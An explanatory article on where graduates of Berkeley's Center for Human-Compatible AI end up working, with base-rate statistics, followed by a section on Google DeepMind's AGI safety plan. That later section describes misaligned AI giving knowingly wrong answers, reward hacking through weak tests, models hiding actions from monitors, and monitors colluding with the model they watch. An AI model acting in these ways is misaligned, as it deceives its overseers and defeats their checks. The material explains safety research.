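# Career paths of doctoral students and postdocs from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

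## The center and the people who train there

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe and under human control. CHAI's notice *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) announced the center's opening on August 29, 2016. Its founder and director is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Much of the center's research comes from doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate). Those who have left now work mainly in AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

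CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), but it has always included researchers at other universities. Russell's seven co-investigators at the launch included two professors at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan, and *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) still described branches at both. Open Philanthropy funded the launch with $5,555,550 over five years, reasoning that an academic center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and work on it (*UC berkeley — Center for human-compatible AI*, 2016). By June 2022 its grants to CHAI had passed $17.1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The center is still active, and it planned its tenth annual workshop for June 2026 and invited about 250 people (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

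### The aim and the assistance game

According to CHAI's *About*, the center's goal is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". "Provably" is meant literally. Russell (2023) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that someone must be able to prove that a system will work across a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones, and that seeming to work is not enough.

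The word "reorient" refers to a complaint about how researchers normally build AI. In what Russell calls the standard model, a person fixes an objective, such as winning a chess game or reaching the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. This did little harm when the machine was a robot confined to a laboratory. A more capable machine in the wider world can achieve exactly what someone asked for and cause a disaster in the process, which Russell calls the King Midas problem. He was still making the argument ten years after the launch. In an interview covered by InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that perfectly aligning a machine with people, so that it knows exactly what they want, is an unattainable goal.

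CHAI's alternative is a machine whose objective is to help people get what they prefer. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats people's behavior as evidence of them. The center's main model, the assistance game, expresses this idea mathematically. In it, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

Suppose, for example, that a household robot is helping a woman pack for a trip, and both do well if the suitcase suits the trip. Only she knows whether she is going to the beach or to a ski resort, so the robot at first treats the two as equally likely. She packs a toothbrush, which doesn't help the robot work out where she is going, because she would take one anywhere. Then she packs a swimsuit. If she would do that at this point on 80 percent of beach trips and 20 percent of ski trips, since some ski hotels have pools, the robot should now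 put the chance of a beach trip at 80 percent.

Suppose a robot is packing a woman's suitcase and thinks there is an 80% chance she is going to the beach. Packing beach things gains 10 points if she is and loses 10 if she is not, so packing them at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. If the robot shows her a beach towel first and lets her say no, it gains 10 points in the beach case and loses nothing in the other, for an average of 8. So the robot does better by letting her stop it. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain of the destination, and it shrinks if she is likely to stop the robot by mistake. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at CHAI, worked out the general version with his advisers in a 2017 paper on the "off-switch game". They found that a robot unsure of what people value is more likely to let a person turn it off.

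The formal definition adds little to the suitcase example. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines the game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a set of possible goals, a reward function that both players share, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The machine's strategy may depend on everything it has seen, but not on the goal itself. Solving the game means finding the pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected total discounted reward.

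The solution to an assistance game is a pair of strategies, one for the person and one for the machine, so the person can help too. The woman with the suitcase can pack the swimsuit before the toothbrush, because the swimsuit is better evidence of what kind of trip she is taking. In ordinary reward learning, a machine infers what people want from their behavior or feedback, whether or not they are trying to teach it. In an assistance game, teaching can help, and the machine has to take that into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states that what the machine should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what the person would have done if the goal had been different.

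Some of these ideas came from outside CHAI. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers described the assistance game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* also credits Fern and colleagues, who had studied a similar problem as "hidden-goal MDPs" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions made in sequence). Not everyone at the center works on assistance games. Russell's 2023 report also lists recommender systems, attacks on deep-learning systems, cooperation among several agents, and the social effects of AI.

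CHAI sends most of its papers to the most selective general conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, because Russell wants the new model to become normal practice rather than stay within a small safety community. As a side effect, CHAI graduates leave with a publication record that any AI employer can evaluate, whether or not that employer cares about safety.

### How a person comes to be "at CHAI"

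CHAI grants no degrees, so anyone who wants to do a doctorate there applies to a Berkeley graduate program in the ordinary way. Applicants may mention the center, but CHAI says in *Work With Us* that it cannot review or comment on applications and will discuss supervision only after Berkeley has admitted the student. After admission, the student is connected to CHAI through their adviser.

CHAI's doctoral students usually have Russell as an adviser, often alongside a second professor. CHAI's *Our People* page, as archived in September 2026, has entries for 20 current doctoral students. Eleven entries list Russell as an adviser, and five of those also list a second professor. One lists only Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist on CHAI's faculty, and the other eight list no adviser. Some of these ties overlap in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi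 and colleagues, July 2026), whose coauthors include Russell, Nika Haghtalab, a Berkeley professor with a looser tie to the center, and Mark Bedaywi, a student whom Russell and Haghtalab advise together.

"CHAI student" can therefore mean different things. Vael Gates earned a doctorate in neuroscience, advised by the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Rohin Shah began a Berkeley doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, in 2014 and joined CHAI only in the fourth year. Dorsa Sadigh, whom the center counts among its alumni, was a Berkeley doctoral student from 2012 to 2017, and CHAI did not exist for most of that time.

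Postdocs have a more direct tie to the center because it recruits them itself. It calls most of them research fellows. The fellowship lasts two years, with a possible third, and pays on Berkeley's salary scales. Candidates need a doctorate in a technical subject such as computer science, statistics or mathematics, and a record of good published research, but they don't need prior experience in AI safety. Fellows have wide freedom to choose their projects and may teach or advise younger students. Of the seven on the September 2026 list, five describe themselves as working with Russell or under his supervision. Another person on the list, Brian Judge, is a fellow in AI policy with a doctorate in political science.

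CHAI also employs research scientists and research engineers. The engineers build software and run experiments, and may not have a doctorate. Cody Wild and Steven Wang were research engineers there from 2018 to 2021. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, interns typically stay for 12 to 16 weeks, work on one project with one mentor, and earn $5,000 a month if they come in person. Many are students at other universities. Some interns later become doctoral students at CHAI, as Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Julian Yocum and Michelle Li did.

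The professors fall into two groups. The core faculty are those CHAI lists as its faculty, and some of them teach elsewhere: Bart Selman at Cornell, Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan, and Griffiths at Princeton. Affiliates have a looser tie to the center and work in a much wider range of subjects, including philosophy, sociology, law and economics. A few affiliates, such as the author Brian Christian, are not professors. Members of either group can also have other affiliations. The research group of Emma Pierson, one of the core faculty, described itself in April 2026 as affiliated with BAIR, CHAI and a Berkeley health-computing program (Pierson Lab, 2026).

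The table compares the center's size in Russell's April 2022 report with the list of September 2026.

| Group | April 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core faculty | 9 | 10 |
| Affiliates | 18 | 30 |
| Doctoral students | roughly 25 | 20 |
| Postdocs (research fellows) | no separate figure | 7 |
| Research scientists, engineers and associates | no separate figure | 6 |
| Staff | 5 | 3 |

Most of the growth is among affiliates, who have the weakest ties to the center. The number of doctoral students seems to have fallen, and only one of the 20 on the list started in fall 2025. But these figures are rough, because CHAI does not keep the page fully up to date. Seven of the 20 started in 2019 or 2020 and may well have finished. Another enrolled in 2023, but the page still shows a biography written before that student left college.

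The same caution applies to the page's "Alumni" section, the closest thing to a public list of who has left. It mixes former doctoral students and postdocs with engineers, a former undergraduate and a former director of partnerships. It also omits some graduates. Scott Emmons, who completed a doctorate with Russell, is listed among the affiliates instead. Andrea Bajcsy, listed as a recent graduate in Russell's 2023 report, does not appear at all.

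### What a graduate can do next

The four main options after a PhD in AI are a company job, a faculty post, a postdoc and a nonprofit job. Russell's report for the year to May 2023 names four CHAI graduates, who each took a different one. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Paria Rashidinejad took a postdoc at BAIR, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, a new safety research nonprofit.

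Companies generally pay the most, often partly in shares, and the leading ones have far more computing power than any university. They also have the strongest models, some of which they never release. Someone who wants to study how such a model behaves during training more or less has to work for the company training it. But the company has a say in what its researchers work on and can stop them from publishing.

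Professors choose their own questions, publish what they like and train their own students, and tenure, if they get it, protects these freedoms. But they must raise money for students and equipment, spend time teaching, and mostly work with smaller models or with whatever access a company will give them.

A postdoc offers much of a professor's freedom to publish but not the job security. Postdocs usually use the position to build a record before applying for faculty jobs, and the pay is modest by AI industry standards. Even a more senior research post at CHAI is temporary. In January 2026, UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a one-year position for an assistant research scientist at the center, with base pay of $124,200 to $156,000, which could be extended if performance and funding allowed.

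Nonprofits are harder to generalize about. Most depend on donations, and they tend to pay less than the big companies and have much less computing power. Many publish freely, since donors often support them for their public research. But those that test companies' unreleased models may have to accept limits on what they can say in exchange for access.

A graduate's choice between academia and industry doesn't have to be permanent. Abbeel, a Berkeley professor since 2008, also worked as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, when CHAI was getting started.

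## Where former students and postdocs work, and how that compares with other AI graduates

Former CHAI doctoral students and postdocs have gone in similar numbers to companies, universities and nonprofits. In September 2026 CHAI's alumni roster had 22 names, including 15 doctoral students and three postdocs. Of these 18, seven work at companies, five are professors, five work at nonprofits, and one, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, is chief executive of Hortus AI. The count excludes the research engineers Cody Wild and Steven Wang, a former undergraduate, George Matheos, and Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran the center's partnerships.

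The table gives each person's job as CHAI listed it in September 2026.

| Name | Role and years at Berkeley | Listed job | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Dennis | Doctoral student, 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Company |
| Thanard Kurutach | Doctoral student, 2016–2020 | AI/ML research scientist, Cruise | Company |
| Smitha Milli | Doctoral student, 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Meta FAIR | Company |
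| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student, 2014–2020 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Company |
| Sam Toyer | Doctoral student, 2018–2024 | Member of technical staff, OpenAI | Company |
| Alex Turner | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Company |
| Olivia Watkins | Doctoral student, 2019–2024 | Member of technical staff, OpenAI | Company |
| Erdem Biyik | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | Faculty |
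| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Doctoral student, 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton | Faculty |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT | Faculty |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2017–2021 | Assistant professor, Oregon State | Faculty |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Doctoral student, 2012–2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford | Faculty |
| Lawrence Chan | Doctoral student, "2023" only | Member of technical staff, METR | Nonprofit |
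| Daniel Filan | Doctoral student, no years given | Research manager, MATS | Nonprofit |
| Vael Gates | Doctoral student, 2016–2021 | Head of community, FAR.AI | Nonprofit |
| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student, 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR.AI | Nonprofit |
| Dan Hendrycks | Doctoral student, 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Doctoral student, 2015–2021 | Chief executive, Hortus AI | Other |

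All five people at nonprofits were doctoral students. Two of the three postdocs became professors, compared with three of the 15 doctoral students. The company jobs are concentrated at Google DeepMind, with three people, and OpenAI, with two.

### Errors and omissions in the roster

Most of the jobs are listed without dates, and at least one listing is old. Kurutach is listed as working at Cruise, which developed robotaxis until December 2024, when General Motors announced that it would stop funding that work and absorb the company.

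In other entries, CHAI seems to have updated the job title but not the biography. Gates is listed as "Head of Community" at FAR.AI, but in the biography Gates is about to start a Stanford postdoc that began in 2021. Gilbert's biography has him about to join Cornell Tech, and Biyik's has him joining the University of Southern California in 2023. The titles are therefore probably more recent than the biographies, but it is unclear how recent they are.

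The dates also differ between sources. CHAI announced at the time that Fisac had started at Princeton in the summer of 2020, but Russell gave the start date as July 2021 in his April 2022 report. Kurutach's years on the roster end in 2020, but he graduated in 2021 according to his biography. These differences don't change what kind of job anyone holds, but they matter for comparisons with other graduates of the same year.

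The bigger problem is missing people. Besides Scott Emmons, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Andrea Bajcsy, the Carnegie Mellon professor, at least three others who finished doctorates are not on the roster:

- Paria Rashidinejad, another graduate from Russell's 2023 report, is still among CHAI's current research fellows.
- Hanlin Zhu was one of 37 new doctoral graduates in a showcase published by BAIR (2026), which gave his next job as member of technical staff at OpenAI.
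- Niklas Lauffer was in the same showcase, with a job as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Russell advised both Zhu and Lauffer, each together with a second professor. In September 2026 CHAI still showed them as current students.

Up to seven more students may have finished. The roster lists Arnaud Fickinger, Rachel Freedman, Micah Carroll, Cassidy Laidlaw, Aly Lidayan, Jessy Lin and Yuxi Liu as current students, but they began in 2019 or 2020. Of the 13 doctoral students whose first and last years are both on the roster, 11 took six years or less. By the fall of 2026 these seven had been enrolled for six or seven years, so most have probably finished or are about to.

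CHAI has also made the opposite mistake and counted a postdoc as a new PhD. Russell reported that six CHAI students completed doctorates between July 2020 and December 2021 and took jobs at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State and Cruise. The correct number is five, because Mohan, who went to Oregon State, had earned her doctorate at UCLA before she came to Berkeley. Elsewhere in the report, Russell describes her as finishing a postdoc, as does CHAI in its notice congratulating that year's alumni.

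### A recount under two definitions

How many of these people count as CHAI alumni depends on the definition, and two reasonable ones give different pictures.

The narrow definition covers only people with a Berkeley doctorate who spent at least two academic years at Berkeley after the center opened in August 2016. There must also be a record that they finished, such as an end date on the roster or a place on a list of graduates. This definition removes the three postdocs. It also removes Sadigh, who finished in 2017, and Filan and Chan, whose biographies still describe them as doctoral students. It adds the five missing graduates.

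The broad definition keeps everyone among the roster's 18 and adds the same five.

| Destination | Roster | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Faculty posts | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Postdoc | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hortus AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Share at companies | 39% | 53% | 43% |

On the roster, companies are one of three destinations of similar size. Under the narrow definition, more than half of the graduates work at companies, three times as many as at nonprofits. A few people account for the difference. Three of the five missing graduates went to companies, and both students without a recorded doctorate work at nonprofits.

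Of the ten company jobs under the broad definition, eight are at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

The seven long-enrolled students could change the company share again. If all seven have left and none went to a company, the share under the broad definition falls to 10 of 30, or 33 percent. If all seven went to companies, it rises to 17 of 30, or 57 percent.

An even broader count that included all students of CHAI's affiliated professors would mostly describe Berkeley rather than CHAI, because several of those professors run large groups there that have little to do with the center. Kunhe Yang is one student whom this count would add. Yang's adviser was Nika Haghtalab, a CHAI affiliate, and Yang coauthored a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning with Russell, Rashidinejad and Zhu. BAIR listed Yang's next job as a postdoc at Stanford.

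### Where other AI doctorates go

These shares mean little without a base rate for how often comparable people who did not train at CHAI end up in the same kinds of job. The main source for North America is the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of university computing departments. The association invited 226 academic units in the United States and Canada, and 141 took part.

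The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that American universities in the survey awarded 2,093 computing doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year. Departments knew what 1,515 of the graduates did next. Of those, 61.7 percent took first jobs in industry, 32.2 percent in academia and 2.9 percent in government. Another 2.4 percent were self-employed or in some other situation, and 0.7 percent were unemployed.

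The national figure is less precise than its decimal point suggests, because the jobs of 578 graduates are unknown. Industry's true share was 45 percent if none of them went to industry and 72 percent if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely.

Those numbers cover all of computing. The latest figures for AI alone are a year older and appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which takes them from the same Taulbee series. It gives industry's share of new AI doctorates in 2024 as 65 percent in the text and 62.75 percent in a chart. Both figures count the same 288 people. The 65 percent figure is their share of the 442 graduates who went to industry, academia or government, while the lower figure also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in the "other" group in the total.

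Industry's share of AI doctorates peaked at 77 percent in 2022. Over the next two years, the number of people going to industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. The decline in industry's share may not have lasted. The Computing Research Association found that industry's share across computing as a whole fell to 54.8 percent in 2024 before rising to 61.4 percent in 2025, among departments that reported every year.

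A little over 60 percent of AI doctoral graduates go to industry and a little under a third go to academia. Of the former CHAI students and postdocs on the roster, 39 percent work at companies and 28 percent are professors. The academic shares are close, but CHAI seems to have a smaller share in industry and a larger share at nonprofits.

The comparison is uncertain because the survey has no category for nonprofits. A department with a graduate at METR might report the job under "industry" or "other". If departments generally choose "industry", the comparable figure for CHAI is 12 of 18, or 67 percent, and 13 of 18 with Gilbert included. CHAI's people would then be at least as likely as other graduates to go to "industry", and the difference would be in which organizations they chose.

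The comparison also depends on the year of graduation. The AI Index chart has figures for every year since 2010, which allows a fairer comparison for the 13 doctoral students whose finishing year is on the roster. If each had gone to industry at the rate for AI doctorates in that year, about nine would have done so, but only six are at companies.

Even that comparison mixes first jobs with later ones, because the Taulbee survey records what people do straight after the doctorate, while CHAI lists a later job for anyone who has moved since. After Berkeley, Gates and Gilbert took postdocs, which the survey would count as academia, before moving to FAR.AI and Hortus AI. Milli held a postdoc before Meta, and Fisac worked at Waymo, the driverless-car company, before Princeton.

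First jobs are on record for 11 CHAI graduates, counting the five actual doctoral graduates in Russell's 2022 report, the four in his 2023 report, and Zhu and Lauffer. Five went to companies, five to universities and one, Gleave, to a nonprofit. By this measure, CHAI graduates started in academia somewhat more often than other computing graduates. The roster shows more people at nonprofits, but some of them moved there after a first job elsewhere or before finishing the degree. Chan, for example, was working at METR while still enrolled.

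The closest comparison group is the rest of BAIR, whose students attend the same university and often share the same advisers. Of the 37 graduates in the 2026 showcase, 23 described a next step, two of them too vaguely to classify. Excluding those two, as well as Zhu and Lauffer, leaves 19 people. Fourteen were going to companies, including one who had co-founded a startup, and four to universities. The other, Haozhi Qi, had both a job at Amazon and a faculty post at the University of Chicago. None of the 19 named a nonprofit.

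Zhu and Lauffer were also the only graduates in the showcase to name OpenAI or Google DeepMind as their next employer. The others who went to companies mostly chose smaller AI firms, robotics companies or makers of driverless cars.

This is a single year's class, and 14 of the 37 gave no next step, mostly because they were still looking for work. CHAI's alumni left over roughly a decade, and several of the organizations they joined did not exist for the first half of that period. The comparison is suggestive about nonprofits but weak evidence about everything else.

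### What 18 people can support

Seven of 18 is 39 percent, but a group this small could easily have produced a different number by luck. The usual way to express this is a 95 percent interval. Suppose that everyone who trains at CHAI has the same chance, *p*, of ending up at a company, and that each person's outcome is independent of the others. The interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with seven out of 18. In the Wilson method, which works better than the textbook formula for small groups, these are the values for which

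|7/18 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/18)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the true chance and the share seen in a group of 18. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent. Solving for *p* gives a range of about 20 to 61 percent.

Somewhere between one in five and three in five CHAI alumni go to a company in the long run, and the roster isn't enough to narrow that range. The upper figure is about the same as the national rate.

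The evidence that CHAI's former students and postdocs go to companies less often than other AI graduates is borderline by the conventional standard, and it does not hold up under small changes to the analysis. The range stops just short of the survey's national rate of 61.7 percent. If CHAI's people went to companies at that rate, a group of 18 would include seven or fewer company employees only about 4 percent of the time. Counting Hortus AI as a company raises the figure to eight of 18 and the range to between 25 and 66 percent, which includes the national rate. The ranges under the broad definition (26 to 63 percent) and the narrow one (31 to 74 percent) also include it. If the 13 doctoral students went to companies at the survey's rates for their own graduation years, six or fewer would be at companies about 6 percent of the time.

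The evidence for a difference in the nonprofit share is slightly stronger. If the five nonprofit jobs had been distributed at random among the 18 people on the roster and the 19 other BAIR graduates with a clear destination, all five would have gone to CHAI's people about 2 percent of the time. Under the narrow definition, with three nonprofit jobs and 17 CHAI graduates, the figure is about 10 percent. It is reasonable to think that CHAI's people go to nonprofits more often than their peers do, but how much more often is unclear.

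Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they account only for chance. They assume that the 18 are a random sample of the people who trained at CHAI, but the names come from a web page that someone at the center updated, probably when a person left and somebody remembered to add them. The omissions are not random, since three of the five people known to be missing went to companies. A larger roster kept in the same way would narrow the intervals without correcting this bias.

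The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because students at a small center share advisers, write papers together and hear about jobs from one another. Gleave founded FAR.AI, and Gates later joined it. Dennis, Shah, Turner and Emmons work at Google DeepMind, and Lauffer was headed there. When one person's choice affects another's, a sample of 18 people provides less information than 18 independent choices would. If it provided only as much as 12 independent choices, the interval would widen to 17–66 percent.

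The interval is arguably unnecessary for describing where these 18 people work, because they are the whole population and there is no sampling error. It matters for estimating what the next group of CHAI graduates is likely to do, or what the center's training tends to lead to. Most people who cite the roster are interested in these broader questions, for which it is weaker evidence.

### Former interns

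These counts exclude some of the best-known people connected to CHAI, such as Neel Nanda and Beth Barnes, who were interns there rather than doctoral students or postdocs. Nanda worked with Filan on the inner workings of AI models and went on to lead a Google DeepMind team that studies the same subject. Barnes was in the first group of interns in 2017, worked on algorithms for reward learning, and later founded METR.

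Adding these two people would raise the company share only from 39 to 40 percent and the nonprofit share from 28 to 30 percent. But it would make the center look much more influential, because the center would appear in the early history of two prominent safety groups. Adding only these two means choosing people because they became well known, and any institution looks influential if it counts its famous visitors and leaves out the rest.

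The consistent alternative is to include every intern. CHAI listed 60 former interns in September 2026. One of them, Turner, came back as a postdoc and is already on the roster, so the combined group would have 77 people, 59 of them included only because of an internship. The results would mainly describe people who spent three or four months at the center, often between two degrees elsewhere. A few were well into their careers when they came. Jess Riedel had a doctorate in physics and was on a second postdoc, and Davis Foote had worked on medical imaging at Google.

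Nobody could do this count from CHAI's page either, because most of the interns' biographies date from the internship and describe the person as a "rising senior" or as about to start a master's degree. Barnes's still lists her at OpenAI. Someone would have to trace all 60 individually, and the obscure ones would be the hardest to find.

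## Graduates on research and safety teams at AI companies

Google DeepMind has hired more former CHAI students and postdocs than any other employer. Rohin Shah accepted a job there in July 2020. Michael Dennis joined when he finished his doctorate, and Alex Turner joined after his CHAI fellowship ended in 2023. Scott Emmons was working there by April 2025, and Niklas Lauffer was due to join in 2026.

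The table covers the ten people with jobs at AI companies under the broad definition. Because these jobs aren't necessarily in AI safety, it separates people on safety teams (groups whose stated job is to make the company's systems safe or aligned) from the others.

| Person | Employer | Most recent title on record | Safety team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Google DeepMind | AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead, July 2026 | Yes |
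| Scott Emmons | Google DeepMind | Research scientist, September 2026 | Yes, judging by a 2025 paper |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind until 2026 | Research scientist, Scalable Alignment team | Yes |
| Sam Toyer | OpenAI | Member of technical staff, model safety team, September 2026 | Yes |
| Michael Dennis | Google DeepMind | Researcher, September 2026 | Probably not |
| Smitha Milli | Meta | Research scientist, AI & Society group, September 2026 | No |
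| Thanard Kurutach | Cruise | AI/ML research scientist, undated | No |
| Olivia Watkins | OpenAI | Member of technical staff, September 2026 | Team not named |
| Hanlin Zhu | OpenAI | Member of technical staff, announced 2026 | Team not named |
| Niklas Lauffer | Google DeepMind | Research scientist, announced 2026 | Team not named |

Between four and eight of the ten therefore joined safety teams. Dennis is the hardest to place. CHAI calls him only a "researcher". He works on generating training environments automatically, and he did not co-write the company's main paper on AGI safety, which has 30 authors.

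The earlier count of company employees includes Turner, but he no longer belongs in it because he has left Google DeepMind. He published an essay explaining why in July 2026, but CHAI still listed him there that September.

### Shah's role at Google DeepMind

Shah leads DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. CHAI still lists him as a research scientist, but in July 2026 FAR.AI's page *Rohin Shah* listed him as a team lead. In December 2025 he described the job to Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, stressing that he was not speaking for Google. His team tests models for dangerous abilities and writes the safety reports released with new versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It also does longer-term research.

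The team cannot block a release. If Shah thinks a model is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who can recommend against the launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them. Dragan was also one of Shah's three doctoral advisers at Berkeley, as CHAI noted when he took the job.

Shah disagreed that a safety team needs a veto. He thinks that view treats the company as an enemy, and that his job is to give decision-makers the right information. He suggested that outsiders think of an AI company as apathetic, because it can make only a few safety changes at a time. Gemini is a single model that has to follow instructions, run quickly, work in many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that improves safety can damage any of the others, so somebody has to check for those effects.

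### The 2025 plan for AGI safety

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is the fullest public account of the company's plans. At least five of its 30 authors have a tie to the center. Shah is the first author and Dragan the last, and Turner, Emmons and the former CHAI intern Neel Nanda are among the 23 core contributors.

The plan covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. For most risks, Shah and colleagues favor releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. That approach is inadequate for severe harm, so developers have to prepare before they have clear evidence, although early precautions can turn out to be useless or even harmful. Shah's team calls this the evidence dilemma and responds by concentrating on dangers from abilities it can already foresee.

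They have in mind a system at least as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They make four main assumptions about how such systems will arrive:

- Nothing obvious stops AI at the human level. People alone will then struggle to supervise it, so AI has to help with the supervision.
- Very capable systems could plausibly exist by 2030. The authors therefore prefer methods that a company can add quickly to the way it already trains models.
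- AI that does research could speed up the development of better AI, leaving little time to react to new problems.
- Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as companies put in more computing power and research effort, even if progress becomes very fast by the calendar.

The plan depends most on the last of these. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the one before, the team can test its methods on today's models and find the flaws before they become dangerous. A sudden large jump in capability would remove that chance. The authors think such a jump is unlikely, and they don't claim that the plan would work for arbitrarily capable systems.

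They distinguish four sources of harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the AI to do damage, for example to attack a power station's computers. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, perhaps by giving a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. A mistake is harm that the AI didn't foresee, as when a system running the power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs repair. Structural risks come from the way many people, organizations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. The plan leaves out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them, and structural risks, because they usually need new laws or institutions.

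To prevent misuse, the company first works out how an attacker could cause severe harm, then tests whether a model has the abilities the attacker would need. If it does, the company adds protections, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious use, restricting access to approved customers and guarding the model against theft. A separate team then tries to break these protections and is given extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in more effort.

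Misalignment is harder because the developers may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. They could, for instance, have two copies of a model criticize each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other can point it out, and the judge needs only to follow the explanation. The developers would train the model on such judgments. They would also look for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly and train it on those.

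In case that training fails, the paper also proposes treating the AI like an employee whom the company doesn't trust. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything the AI does and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor. Shah told Wiblin that an AI agent should have its own identity on the company's network instead of borrowing a person's. He said it should also have to ask for each permission and give a written reason, so that the company has evidence if the reason turns out to be a lie. The paper warns that training a model to satisfy its monitor may only teach the model to hide what it is doing.

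All of this work should end in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system won't cause severe harm. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable of causing such harm, but the authors thought this might soon stop being true. A developer could argue instead that its monitors would catch any attempt, but then it must show that the monitors, which are also AI, wouldn't cooperate with the model they watch. Other safety cases would rely on the incentives the model had in training, or on a detailed understanding of how it works inside, which the authors think is still a long way off. Shah expects the case for Gemini to rely mainly on monitoring and access control over the medium term.

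Shah and colleagues call this a research agenda, and it includes many methods that nobody has yet shown to work on very capable systems. It also differs from the aim Russell set for CHAI. Shah and colleagues accept that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They recommend mathematical verification as a longer-term investment, not as the company's main plan.

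### Two lines of work from Shah's team

The team's research includes MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a 2025 method that addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, even when the person checking the work wouldn't notice it.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. If it writes thorough tests, they earn 8 points, but its program fails some of them and earns only 2. If it writes slightly weaker tests, they earn 7 points, and its program passes them all and earns 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, counts the points from both steps. The total is 10 points with thorough tests and 17 with weaker ones, so the model learns to write weaker tests.

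MONA trains each step only on the score for that step. Thorough tests now earn 8 points and weak tests 7, so training doesn't reward the model for writing weak tests. Even if the checker couldn't tell the two apart and gave both 8 points, the model would gain nothing by cheating. "Non-myopic approval" means the checker can still reward a step for being useful later, but has to predict its usefulness instead of waiting for the final result.

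But a checker may also mark down a brilliant step that nobody understands. If people had trained a Go program this way, it might never have learned moves that surprised expert players. Shah guessed that the method could still improve today's models, because a score for every step gives them more information than one score at the end. It would also need much more human labor, and the team had not tested whether the improvement would be worth the extra labor.

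Shah's team has also worked on keeping a model's reasoning readable. Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of deception. Shah thinks models can hardly avoid writing out their reasoning on hard problems. Most large models are transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers and can return to the bottom only as written text. If a model has 100 layers and can do at most one reasoning step per layer, it would have to write down intermediate results at least nine times to solve a problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before.

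This shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, not that people will be able to understand it. Shah expects the text to be readable because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and later training changes them much less. In December 2025, his median estimate was that monitoring the chain of thought would stay useful for another four or five years.

By September 2026 Shah was more worried. He and Dragan wrote *The case for reasoning transparency*, one of the first essays from the DeepMind Institute, a new group that publishes on the effects of AGI. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on the *Financial Times*, they saw a worrying decline in how openly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed its reasoning. They thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and regulation could help. They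 also thought companies could keep building more capable models if they designed this transparency into them.

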